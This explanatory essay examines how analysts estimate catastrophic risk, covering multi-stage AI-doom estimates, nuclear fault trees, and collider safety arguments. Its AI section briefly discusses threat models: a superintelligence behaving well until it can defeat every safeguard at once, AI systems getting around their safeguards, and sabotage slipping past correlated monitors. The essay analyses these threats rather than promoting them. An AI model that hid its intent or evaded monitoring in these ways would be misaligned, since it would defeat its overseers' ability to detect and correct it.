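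Tversky and Kahneman questioned professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The typical answers (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion. Critics have suggested that people took "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, but that kind of misreading doesn't explain the forecasters' answers, because neither group had seen the other's question and so had no contrast to misread. The invasion gave people a reason for the break in relations that they might not have thought of otherwise.

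Accounts of AI catastrophe can have the same effect on readers. A story in which an AI system steals money, hires unwitting helpers and releases an engineered virus may seem more likely than the bare statement that AI will cause human extinction, although each added detail makes the story less probable. But a person who gives the bare statement a tiny probability may just not have thought of any way it could happen.

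In 1994 Tversky and Derek Koehler reported that people usually give a category a higher total probability when they judge its parts separately, an effect of "unpacking" the category. Students put the chance that a random American death came from natural causes at 58% on average. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. The total for unnatural causes rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately.

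More than 90% of American deaths were natural, so unpacking made the students' estimates more accurate for natural causes and less accurate for unnatural ones. A list can remind people of real possibilities, but it also draws attention to unlikely ones. In an argument about catastrophe, the writer chooses which outcome to unpack. A list of ways AI could kill us will tend to raise a reader's estimate of the risk, and a list of survival stories, like the one by Cappelen and colleagues, will tend to lower it.

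Multiplying stages is a good guard against the conjunction fallacy, because a product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor. But *Multiple Stage Fallacy* warns that long chains of stages may sound more persuasive to people who have just learned about the conjunction fallacy from the Linda problem.

### The case for multiplying anyway

Yudkowsky says that he has never reasoned by multiplying stages and advises others not to. His advice goes too far, because the chain rule is a theorem and gives the right answer for any number of stages if the conditional probabilities are right. The three errors he describes are all in what people put into the calculation or how they interpret the product. Some commenters complained that the word "fallacy" encourages people to dismiss an estimate just because it has stages, without finding a stage that is wrong. Another commenter, who had taken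 part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

Carlsmith points out that forecasting the conclusion directly, or using very few premises, can also mislead, because it can hide how many things have to be true. Someone who says there is a 30% chance of catastrophe through his six premises is committed to conditional probabilities that average about 82%. Those probabilities may be correct, but the person should be able to defend them, and the 30% figure alone doesn't show them.

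Multiplying stages does not always produce a low number either, as Soares's 77% shows. It can also expose an inconsistency. Another reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had named the multiple-stage fallacy among his concerns. His figures for the six premises multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Neither number alone would have revealed the 21-point gap, which may come from routes outside the six premises or from stage figures that were too low.

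Carlsmith tried to test whether his answer depended on the wording. In one version he cut the six premises to three and gave them 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. In two others he reversed the argument and estimated the chances that things would go well, which came to about 95%. The agreement between these results is weak evidence that the wording made no difference, because he already had his original figures in mind and deliberately made the versions consistent with each other. He says the exercise probably does little to remove bias. A better test would give each version to different people, as Tversky and Kahneman did with their forecasters. Carlsmith also suggests splitting the argument into more premises, to bring out any assumptions still hidden in the six.

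### Transformative AI by 2043

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) used the same method to reach a much more confident conclusion in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*. They estimated the chance that within twenty years AI would be able to do nearly any human job at low cost. They gave 60% to finding the algorithms, 40% to training them fast enough, 16% to running them for under $25 an hour, 60% to building cheap and capable robots, and 46% to producing enough chips and power. They also considered five things that could derail progress (regulation, delays caused by AI itself, war, pandemics and economic depression), and put the chance of escaping each between 70% and 95%. The ten factors multiply to 0.4%.

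This forecast is about a technology rather than a catastrophe, and it sets no upper limit on the risk of catastrophe. A superhuman system that was too expensive for ordinary work would not count as transformative under the forecast's strict definition, but it might still be dangerous.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders handle conditioning better than their critics sometimes allow. They agree that their factors are strongly correlated, and say that their forecast for chip production would be far below 46% if it were not conditional on the earlier steps. But 46% still looks low. By that stage in the argument, AI can do nearly any job for less than $25 an hour and good robots are cheap, so demand for chips would be immense, and AI systems could help design and build the factories. The allowance for derailment may also count the same danger twice. If all the technical steps have succeeded by 2043, then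 no war or pandemic has stopped them, so the estimate should not be multiplied again by the chance of avoiding one, unless the earlier figures already assume a calm world.

The estimate also shows how avoiding extreme probabilities can lower the product of ten stages. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that a result above 10% would require probabilities that "feel unreasonably high". But moving each of their figures halfway to 100%, so that they run from 58% to 97.5%, raises the product from 0.4% to 12%. In an exchange with a critic, one of the two defended the small product as a consequence of their uncertainty about the future. Uncertainty about ten separate requirements does make it unlikely that all ten will hold, but uncertainty about the future is a strange reason to be 99.6% confident that something will not happen in twenty years.

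The critic's main objection was that the stages are not all required, because success in one can make up for failure in another. For example, better algorithms need less computing power. He compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by requiring all five to be above average. If each has an even chance, all five will be above average only about 3% of the time, but the sum will be above average half the time. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders deny making this mistake. They say their conditional probabilities deal with it, and they do consider algorithms more efficient than the brain in the section on computing costs. But conditioning alone cannot fix the problem, because the product leaves out every future in which a target missed in one stage is made up for in another.

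AI progress since 2023 counts against their estimates for the software stages. One of the two wrote at the time that we clearly did not have the algorithms and data for artificial general intelligence, and cited self-driving cars as evidence that learning from the real world would be slow. He conceded that AI might first become excellent at AI research, then use that skill to master everything else. By late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so this route has become a serious possibility. Robots and chip factories are further behind, and seventeen years remain, so events have not refuted the forecast. But setting both software stages to 100% and leaving the rest unchanged would raise the overall estimate from 0.4% to only 1.7%. That is still too low, because software this capable should also change our expectations about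 costs, robots and chips. Carlsmith's later figures need another look for the same reason. The 0.4% estimate was hard to justify in 2023 and is not credible now.

### Bentham's Bulldog's five stages

A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog has made a similar calculation about doom itself. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* is his review of a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. He lists five ways out, each conditional on the earlier ones having failed:

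- a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents;
- a 70% chance that ordinary training aligns them;
- a 70% chance that researchers solve alignment by more sophisticated methods;
- a 60% chance that people shut AI down after it has a frightening near miss;
- a 20% chance that it is unable to kill or disempower everyone.

Doom requires all five to fail, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. He finds this number alarming, and compares the world to a passenger in a car driven by a ten-year-old. He also puts the chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8%. Unlike Carlsmith, he sets no deadline, and when Harms asked, he said he meant any time until the very distant future.

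Harms accuses Bentham's Bulldog of all three errors. On conditioning, he replies that his figures already assume the earlier safeguards have failed. They do, but it is odd that both alignment figures are 70%. If ordinary training failed to align a superintelligence, that would be evidence that alignment is harder than he had thought, and it should lower his hopes for the methods researchers try next. It might also lower his confidence that people would notice the danger in time. If we reduce his figure for the later methods to 50% and his figure for noticing in time to 40%, the risk rises to 6.5%.

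Bentham's Bulldog uses only five probabilities, and they are not especially hedged, so the bias toward the middle distorts the result less here than in the forecast for 2043. They are still guesses, and small changes in them greatly alter the estimated risk. Lowering every safeguard's chance by ten percentage points gives a risk of 7.2%, and raising every one by ten points gives 0.7%. He changed one of the five by this much himself. He had given a 30% chance that AI would be unable to kill everyone, partly because he thought that advanced models needed a data center to run, but he cut it to 20% after learning that a personal computer might soon be enough.

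Harms's most persuasive argument is that the stages leave out some routes to catastrophe. The alignment stages concern most AI systems, but a single hostile one might be able to hold humanity hostage with a biological weapon even if the rest behave well. People might also lose control gradually by handing over more and more decisions to keep up with competitors, without any near miss that would frighten them into stopping. An estimate of the total risk of AI doom should include these possibilities, and neither the 2.6% nor the 8% clearly does.

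AI progress to late 2026 affects this estimate much less than the one for 2043, because Bentham's Bulldog already expected superintelligence. Raising the chance that someone builds it from 90% to 97% moves his answer only from 2.6% to 2.8%. The behavior of the new systems matters more. He had based his hopes for ordinary training partly on the observation that existing models were nice and friendly. When Harms objected that several had behaved badly, he agreed that it was more accurate to say they "weren't agentic" than that they were nice. Many models now act as agents, and methods for aligning and monitoring them remain imperfect, so his 70% for ordinary training looks harder to defend than it did when he wrote. His 60% for a shutdown has not really been tested, because he expects a warning larger than Chernobyl before any AI can take over the world, and nothing on that scale has happened.

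## Fault trees and event trees in engineering risk assessment

For decades, engineers have estimated the probability of accidents that have never happened by multiplying the probabilities of the stages leading to them. Their method, probabilistic risk assessment, maps the ways a system can fail and computes how often accidents should occur. It came to prominence during the Apollo space program (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*) and later spread to nuclear power and chemical plants. Its major advantage over Carlsmith's and Bentham's Bulldog's calculations is that many of its numbers come from counting how often real pumps, valves and switches fail.

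### From a first fault to an accident rate

An assessment starts with a list of initiating events, the faults that could begin an accident. An imaginary reactor, for example, loses its normal cooling once every ten years on average. It has three backup pumps, and any one of them can keep the core from melting.

The analysts then draw an event tree, which runs forward from the initiating event and branches at each safeguard. If the first pump starts, the sequence ends safely. If it fails, the outcome depends on the second pump, and then on the third. Only one of the tree's four paths ends in a melted core, the one where all three pumps fail. Each branch needs a probability that is conditional on the path so far. By the chain rule, multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that path.

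Analysts can estimate how often a pump fails by drawing a fault tree, which works backward from the failure to its possible causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the logic gates that join the causes. Any one cause is enough at an OR gate, while all of them must occur at an AND gate. Suppose a pump fails if its motor breaks (0.4% of the time), a valve sticks (0.3%), or it loses power. It loses power only when the main supply (5%) and a battery (6%) both fail, which happens 0.3% of the time if the two failures are independent. Adding the probabilities of the three causes gives a failure rate of about 1%.

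The last step is to multiply along each path and add up the paths that end in disaster. For the loss of cooling, the result is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001 a year,

or once in ten million years. Now add a second initiating event, a burst pipe that happens once in a thousand years and floods one of the pumps. Only two pumps are left, so this path contributes 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, which is also once in ten million years. The total is one melted core in five million years. The burst pipe is a hundred times rarer than the ordinary loss of cooling, but it adds just as much risk because it takes a safeguard with it.

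### When one cause disables every safeguard

These sums assume that the pumps fail independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that stops all three at once, such as a fire in a room that all their cables pass through. Each pump still fails 1% of the time, so its maintenance record looks the same as before. But the chance that all three fail is now

0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001,

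a thousand times higher than before. The core melts about once in 10,000 years instead of once in five million, and nearly all of the risk comes from the shared cause. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A fourth pump on the same cables would hardly help. Moving one pump's cables to another room would make the ordinary loss of cooling nearly a hundred times less likely to end in a meltdown.

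Dependence had a smaller effect in the earlier example of four unreliable safeguards, where it roughly tripled the chance that all would fail. The effect is much larger when safeguards are reliable, because they almost never fail together by coincidence.

In March 1975, a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The builders had broken the design rules by running the control cables for separate safety systems close together, and the fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems, according to *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven pressure relief valves, and their only source of extra water was a pump meant for another purpose. They repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

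### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

When the fire broke out, a team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was finishing the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, had found Rasmussen's plan persuasive but wondered whether they dared attempt it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The work took three years, involved 60 people and cost about four million dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, which engineers usually call WASH-1400.

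By then, American plants of the type Rasmussen studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. That record alone could rule out only rates above roughly one meltdown in 70 reactor-years, at 95% confidence. Rasmussen's team combined the failure rates of components and arrived at one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, about 300 times lower than that limit. For the 100 reactors expected by 1980, that meant a one-in-200 chance each year of a meltdown somewhere in the country. The team thought that its probabilities might be too high or too low by a factor of five. It predicted that most meltdowns would kill nobody. The executive summary put the chance of a reactor accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, the same as for a meteorite.

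After a congressman complained about that summary, the regulator asked outside experts to review the study. In their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but said that the error bounds were, in general, "greatly understated". They could not tell whether the central estimate was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had made reactors look more dangerous than they were by ignoring the ability of trained operators to improvise in an emergency. But it had also handled common causes poorly and might have missed whole sequences of events, which made reactors look safer. Harold Lewis, the group's chairman, said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that they had no reason to think Rasmussen had misjudged the risk in either direction but were sure he had understated the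 uncertainty.

Some of those bounds came from experts' judgment, and other evidence suggests that experts are poor judges of their own accuracy. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had judged their own uncertainty correctly and erred independently, the chance of all seven missing would have been one in 128.

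Lewis and colleagues also objected to how Rasmussen's team had analyzed the Browns Ferry fire, which the team calculated had a one-in-300 chance of melting the core. The last four relief valves failed because the tank of compressed air they shared ran out, but the team treated their loss as a random event. A formula for random failures gives a precise answer even when chance had little to do with the failure, and here it implied a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner than they did. By the same reasoning, the reviewers wrote, a car that has just gone 250 miles on a full tank of gas has a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

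In January 1979, the commission's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement that withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary. The commission no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable, though it told its staff to make more use of the method. They could use it to compare designs or rank the accidents most in need of attention, but not to calculate absolute failure probabilities without adequate data and a way to account for the uncertainty.

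### How the predictions have held up

The nuclear industry's defenders thought the reviewers had been too harsh. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, cites the Electric Power Research Institute's conclusion that the error bounds were perhaps too narrow, but not necessarily "greatly" so. In its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, the consulting firm Science Applications, Inc., judged that Rasmussen's estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high and that his error bars were 13 times too small. The second finding supports Lewis's main complaint.

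Ten weeks after Hendrie's statement, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident killed nobody directly, as Rasmussen's team had predicted for most meltdowns. It is still the only meltdown at a large American reactor of the kind the team studied. Those reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's central estimate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in that time is 22%. At one in 4,000, the top of his range, it is 71%. Half a century of operation has therefore produced no strong evidence against the central estimate, but cannot confirm it.

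The reviewers had listed tsunamis among the common causes that deserved special attention. In 2011 a tsunami knocked out the backup power at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three cores melted. Anyone adding Fukushima to the record has to decide whether to count it as one failure or three, and the choice changes the observed rate a good deal because there have been so few meltdowns.

The space shuttle provides a clearer test. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as one in 100,000. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA eventually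 flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. The chance of losing at least two was 39% under the engineers' estimate and about one in a million under the managers'.

### Branches that nobody drew

An accident no one thought of has no branch in the tree, so it adds nothing to the total estimated risk. Rasmussen's team screened thousands of possible accidents and thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one. Yet fire does not stand out in their report as a major cause of accidents, even though a fire had nearly caused one before they published it.

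Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested in 1978 whether people notice when a fault tree leaves out causes of failure. They showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might not start, and asked how many of every 100 failures each branch would account for. The tree shown to 93 students had six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems", to which they assigned 7.8% of failures on average. Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six named branches missing. These students should have added the missing branches' share of failures to "all other problems".

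| Who saw the shortened tree | Missing branches | "All other problems" should have received | It received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 professional mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Most of the missing share went to the remaining branches. In the first group, for instance, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start.

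The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, but Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The mechanics did a little better than that description suggests. Compared with mechanics who saw the full tree, those who saw the shortened tree moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students who saw the same shortened tree moved only 16%. The mechanics still overlooked more than half of the missing problems.

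Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, also tested two possible explanations other than forgetting. People may be unsure which branch a problem belongs to, or they may trust the person who drew the tree to have included everything important. Someone who counts a bad ignition switch as a battery problem has remembered the switch but put it on a different branch. Trust is a bigger worry for official risk assessments, because readers have good reason to think the experts were thorough.

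### Applying the method to AI

Carlsmith's six premises form a single path through an event tree, with a personal judgment at every branch. Wisakanto and colleagues have tried to bring AI risk assessment closer to engineering practice. Their assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and its means of acting on the world. For each one, they ask what harm would become possible if it were as strong as it could plausibly be, then trace the steps from there to people being hurt. They choose breadth over precision, a sensible response to the problem of missing branches. They also put likelihoods into wide bands, such as powers of ten, because the evidence does not support exact figures.

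Fault trees and event trees do not transfer easily to AI, for two reasons. First, engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and transformers, measure how often each one fails, and combine the results, but nobody can yet do this with a modern AI model. Second, a capable AI system, unlike a pump, might get around its safeguards and fail in a way its designers never considered.

Models of how criminals might misuse AI have more data to draw on, because people already commit these crimes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers several kinds of cyberattack. For each, it first estimates the harm without AI, then how AI changes four factors: the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the general procedure, which includes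 a simulation that draws many values for each uncertain input to produce a range of results.

Estimates of the harm without AI rely partly on records. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) discusses how these records are scarce and go out of date as attackers adapt to new defenses. Estimates of AI's effect rely mostly on judgment. Researchers can measure a model's score on a test of hacking skill, but someone has to guess what that score means for a real attack on a company. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends asking experts to make this guess, on the grounds that there is little precedent and that nuclear regulators also use expert judgment. The cyberattack researchers also had language models act as experts. If the models and the human experts draw on the same published opinions, their agreement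 is weak evidence that either is right.

Multiplying the probabilities of each stage can also miss a common cause, since one skilled AI model may improve an attacker's chances at every stage. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked variables that give each variable a probability conditional on the variables it depends on. Such a network can include the model's skill as an influence on several stages, so a new test result changes the estimates for all of them.

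For biological attacks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses the formula

risk = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

An attacker has to complete every stage, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each one. If AI triples the chance of getting through a stage that mainly requires information, the overall chance of success triples. AI currently has less effect on stages that require laboratory skill or equipment, but if automated laboratories and biological design tools doubled the chance of success at each of three such stages, the risk would rise eightfold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* contains no figures for the number of attempts or the harm, so the formula does not yet yield a casualty estimate.

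*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) suggests a way to estimate attempts and successes together. The developer of an AI assistant estimates how much time a novice would need to cause a given harm, with and without the assistant, and how many novices would be willing to spend that much time. Experiments can measure part of the time saved, but the number of willing novices is largely a guess.

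The kinds of evidence available for these estimates differ widely:

| Input | Reactor meltdown | AI-enabled cyberattack | Human extinction by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often trouble starts | Plant records; judgment for rare events | Records of past attacks, adjusted by judgment | Judgment |
| How often one safeguard fails | Tests and maintenance records | Tests of AI skill, converted by judgment | Judgment, informed by tests on weaker systems |
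| How often safeguards fail together | A few incidents; mostly judgment | Mostly judgment | Judgment |
| Harm if all of them fail | Physics, weather and population data | Reported losses, adjusted by judgment | Fixed by the definition |

A failure rate requires many trials of the same component under similar conditions. A power company can start a backup pump a thousand times and count the failures. Nobody has tried an alignment or oversight method on a superintelligence, so there is no failure rate to calculate, and a failure might leave no survivors to record it. Tests on existing systems provide some evidence, but each new model is in effect a new component. The threat also changes quickly. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, AI went in less than a year from helping individual hackers to carrying out multi-stage attacks by itself.

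Layered safeguards can produce evidence before a disaster, as Lewis and colleagues pointed out. Suppose an accident requires three independent failures, each with a probability of one in 100 per trial. In 10,000 trials, the first safeguard will fail about a hundred times, while the chance of an accident is only about 1%. The operators can study those hundred failures and fix what caused them. This works less well against a superintelligence that wants to escape control, because it might behave well until it could defeat every safeguard at once. Its intelligence would then be the common cause of all the failures, and operators would have no earlier failures to study.

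Comparing one design with another, which Hendrie's commission still allowed, is the use that carries over best. Suppose a company has two automated monitors that watch an AI system for sabotage, and each misses one attempt in 100. If they fail independently, both will miss one attempt in 10,000. If they are copies of the same model, a trick that gets past one will probably get past the other, and they could both miss close to one in 100. The company can measure this by running the same staged attempts past both monitors and counting how many both miss. It could use that count to judge whether the second monitor is worth having, though not to estimate the probability of extinction.

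## The chance that the risk argument itself is wrong

A risk estimate can be wrong because the analysts left a branch out of a fault tree, relied on a false theory or made an arithmetic error. Their final figure doesn't allow for mistakes they don't know about. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows how a reader can add that allowance.

Suppose physicists report a one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment will destroy the world. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the claim that their argument is sound, meaning free of any error that would change the answer. The physicists have estimated P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if they have made no such error. A reader needs P(X), which also covers the possibility that they have:

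P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

Ord and colleagues imagine an argument that looks very solid, with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. They suppose that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only one in a thousand. The first term is then just under one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. The correction also applies when experts call a disaster impossible, because that sets P(X|A) to zero but leaves the second term unchanged.

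One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw. Journals retract about six in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate by Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, because nobody notices the flaw or thinks it serious enough to retract the paper. On the other hand, some retractions are for misconduct, and physicists may make fewer errors than medical researchers.

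### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts that can each fail. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer starts with a theory of gravity. The astronomer then builds a model, which includes the positions, speeds and masses of the asteroid and the Earth and perhaps the pull of other planets. The last part is the calculation. The argument is sound if the theory and model are adequate and the calculation is correct, so

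P(A) = P(theory) × P(model|theory) × P(calculation).

A theory can be adequate without being strictly true. Newton's theory of gravity is good enough for most asteroids, although Einstein's is more accurate. The last factor is unconditional because Ord and colleagues assume that an arithmetic slip is equally likely whether or not the theory and model are adequate. If the three factors were 99.9%, 99% and 99.5%, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be about 1.6%. That chance includes mistakes that nobody suspects, as well as uncertainty about the model's inputs.

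Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age shows how a theory can fail. He calculated from the planet's heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but physicists had not yet discovered radioactivity, which produces additional heat. The true age is about 4.5 billion years. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 shows how a model can fail. The bomb's designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999, NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

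Ord and colleagues base their estimate of how often people make simple calculation mistakes on hospitals, where staff have strong reasons to calculate correctly. They estimate that 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, so Ord and colleagues suggest one mistake per thousand simple calculations. This figure is a guess based on rather distant evidence, and it counts every mistake, while P(A) depends only on those that change the answer. In a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, but most came from rounding or copying.

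### The safety of particle colliders

In 1999, press reports raised the fear that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, might destroy the Earth. The laboratory's director asked a group of physicists to assess the danger. Their report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, focused mainly on strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing many "strange" quarks, which are rare in nature. A dangerous strangelet would convert the matter around it into more strange matter. This could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps lasted long enough to do harm, a collision could create one, and that lump had a negative charge, since a positive one would repel atomic nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues thought each condition unlikely.

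They also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on the surface of the Moon without destroying it. A group working for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, looked at exploding stars instead. If collisions in space made dangerous strangelets, some would drift into young stars and blow them up. The group calculated from the number of stellar explosions astronomers see that the risk from ten years of RHIC was below two in 100 million.

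Both arguments depend on assumptions. Strangelets made by cosmic rays might hit the Moon so fast that they broke apart before doing harm, while slower ones made in a collider survived. Strangelets made in space might decay before they reached a star. Jaffe and colleagues doubted the assumptions under which these limits would fail, and said their case rested mainly on theory.

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent objected to how both groups had presented their limits. He multiplied the CERN group's limit by the world's six billion people and got 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The group's leader, Alvaro de Rújula, called the multiplication "absurd". The group had also written that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but at the limit it had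 calculated, such a run would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

Kent reports that in the first version of their paper, Jaffe and colleagues described a limit of one in 5,000 as "a comfortable margin of error". That limit allows up to 1.2 million expected deaths. Jaffe and colleagues removed the phrase after Kent complained, but he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get the collider reauthorized based on the revised paper.

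The figure of 120 deaths is an upper limit rather than an estimate, as Kent also stressed. It is the most that the CERN group's argument allowed, provided its assumptions held, and the evidence from the Moon and stars was also consistent with zero risk. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. A one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of at least one error. If an error left the disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance, the risk would be three in a million, or 150 times the published limit.

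In 2005, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the safety case. People can only live on a planet that has survived, so they would see an intact Earth and Moon even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the date of the Earth's formation. If such disasters were common, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk from colliders was below one in a trillion per year. As Ord and colleagues emphasize, RHIC had by then been operating for five years with a flawed safety argument. But the new limit was 2,000 times lower than the CERN group's, so fixing the flaw strengthened the case for safety.

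Before the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up at CERN, its management commissioned another review. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculate that cosmic rays hitting the Earth have already caused the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programs of collisions. The main fear was now that the LHC would make microscopic black holes. One made by a cosmic ray might fly through the planet, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay and grow. Ellis and colleagues therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. If the black holes could grow quickly enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed many of these stars long ago.

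RHIC's results had meanwhile supported the earlier argument about the Moon, which assumed that collisions between iron nuclei resemble those between heavier nuclei such as gold. RHIC had since collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the same model described both the copper and gold results. The speeds of the particles were also consistent with the earlier assumptions. Strangelets would be even less likely at the LHC. Its collisions would be at least as hot as RHIC's, and Ellis and colleagues compare making a strangelet in such heat to making an ice cube in a furnace. The collisions would also have a lower density of the particles needed to form strangelets.

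Ord and colleagues praise the layers in the argument about black holes that Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had worked out in detail. Physicists expect microscopic black holes to evaporate at once. If they did not evaporate, they should carry an electric charge. Those made by cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived. If the black holes were both stable and neutral, the dense stars would show that such black holes grew too slowly to matter. But the final safety review was not a fully independent check on this work, because Mangano was one of the review's five authors. Four of the five, including him, worked at CERN.

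Ord and colleagues still thought the safety report should not settle the question. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the chance of a serious flaw in the report's argument is only one in 10,000, then the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed must be below 0.15%. They wanted an argument for a figure that low.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

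Physicists working on the first atomic bomb had faced a similar question. In 1942, Edward Teller asked a small group at Berkeley whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that J. Robert Oppenheimer was worried enough to take a train to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. Hans Bethe soon calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said that he had been completely certain by the time of the first test in July 1945, but that Compton had never seen his calculations.

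The physicists tried to work out whether burning air would gain energy faster than it lost it. In a report written the year after the test, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin compared the energy released by fusing nitrogen with the energy that escapes as X-rays. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three men estimated it from the size of the nuclei. In their calculations, the losses were always greater than the gains. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the reaction and found it even less likely than the three men had assumed.

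None of this work produced a probability of disaster. The famous figure comes from the writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959. She wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been above "approximately three in one million", and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Bethe replied in 1976 that there had never been such a probability and that ignition was "simply impossible". AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* reprints both statements. Kent found no basis for Buck's figure in the 1946 report. When he asked Bethe through a colleague, Bethe answered that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

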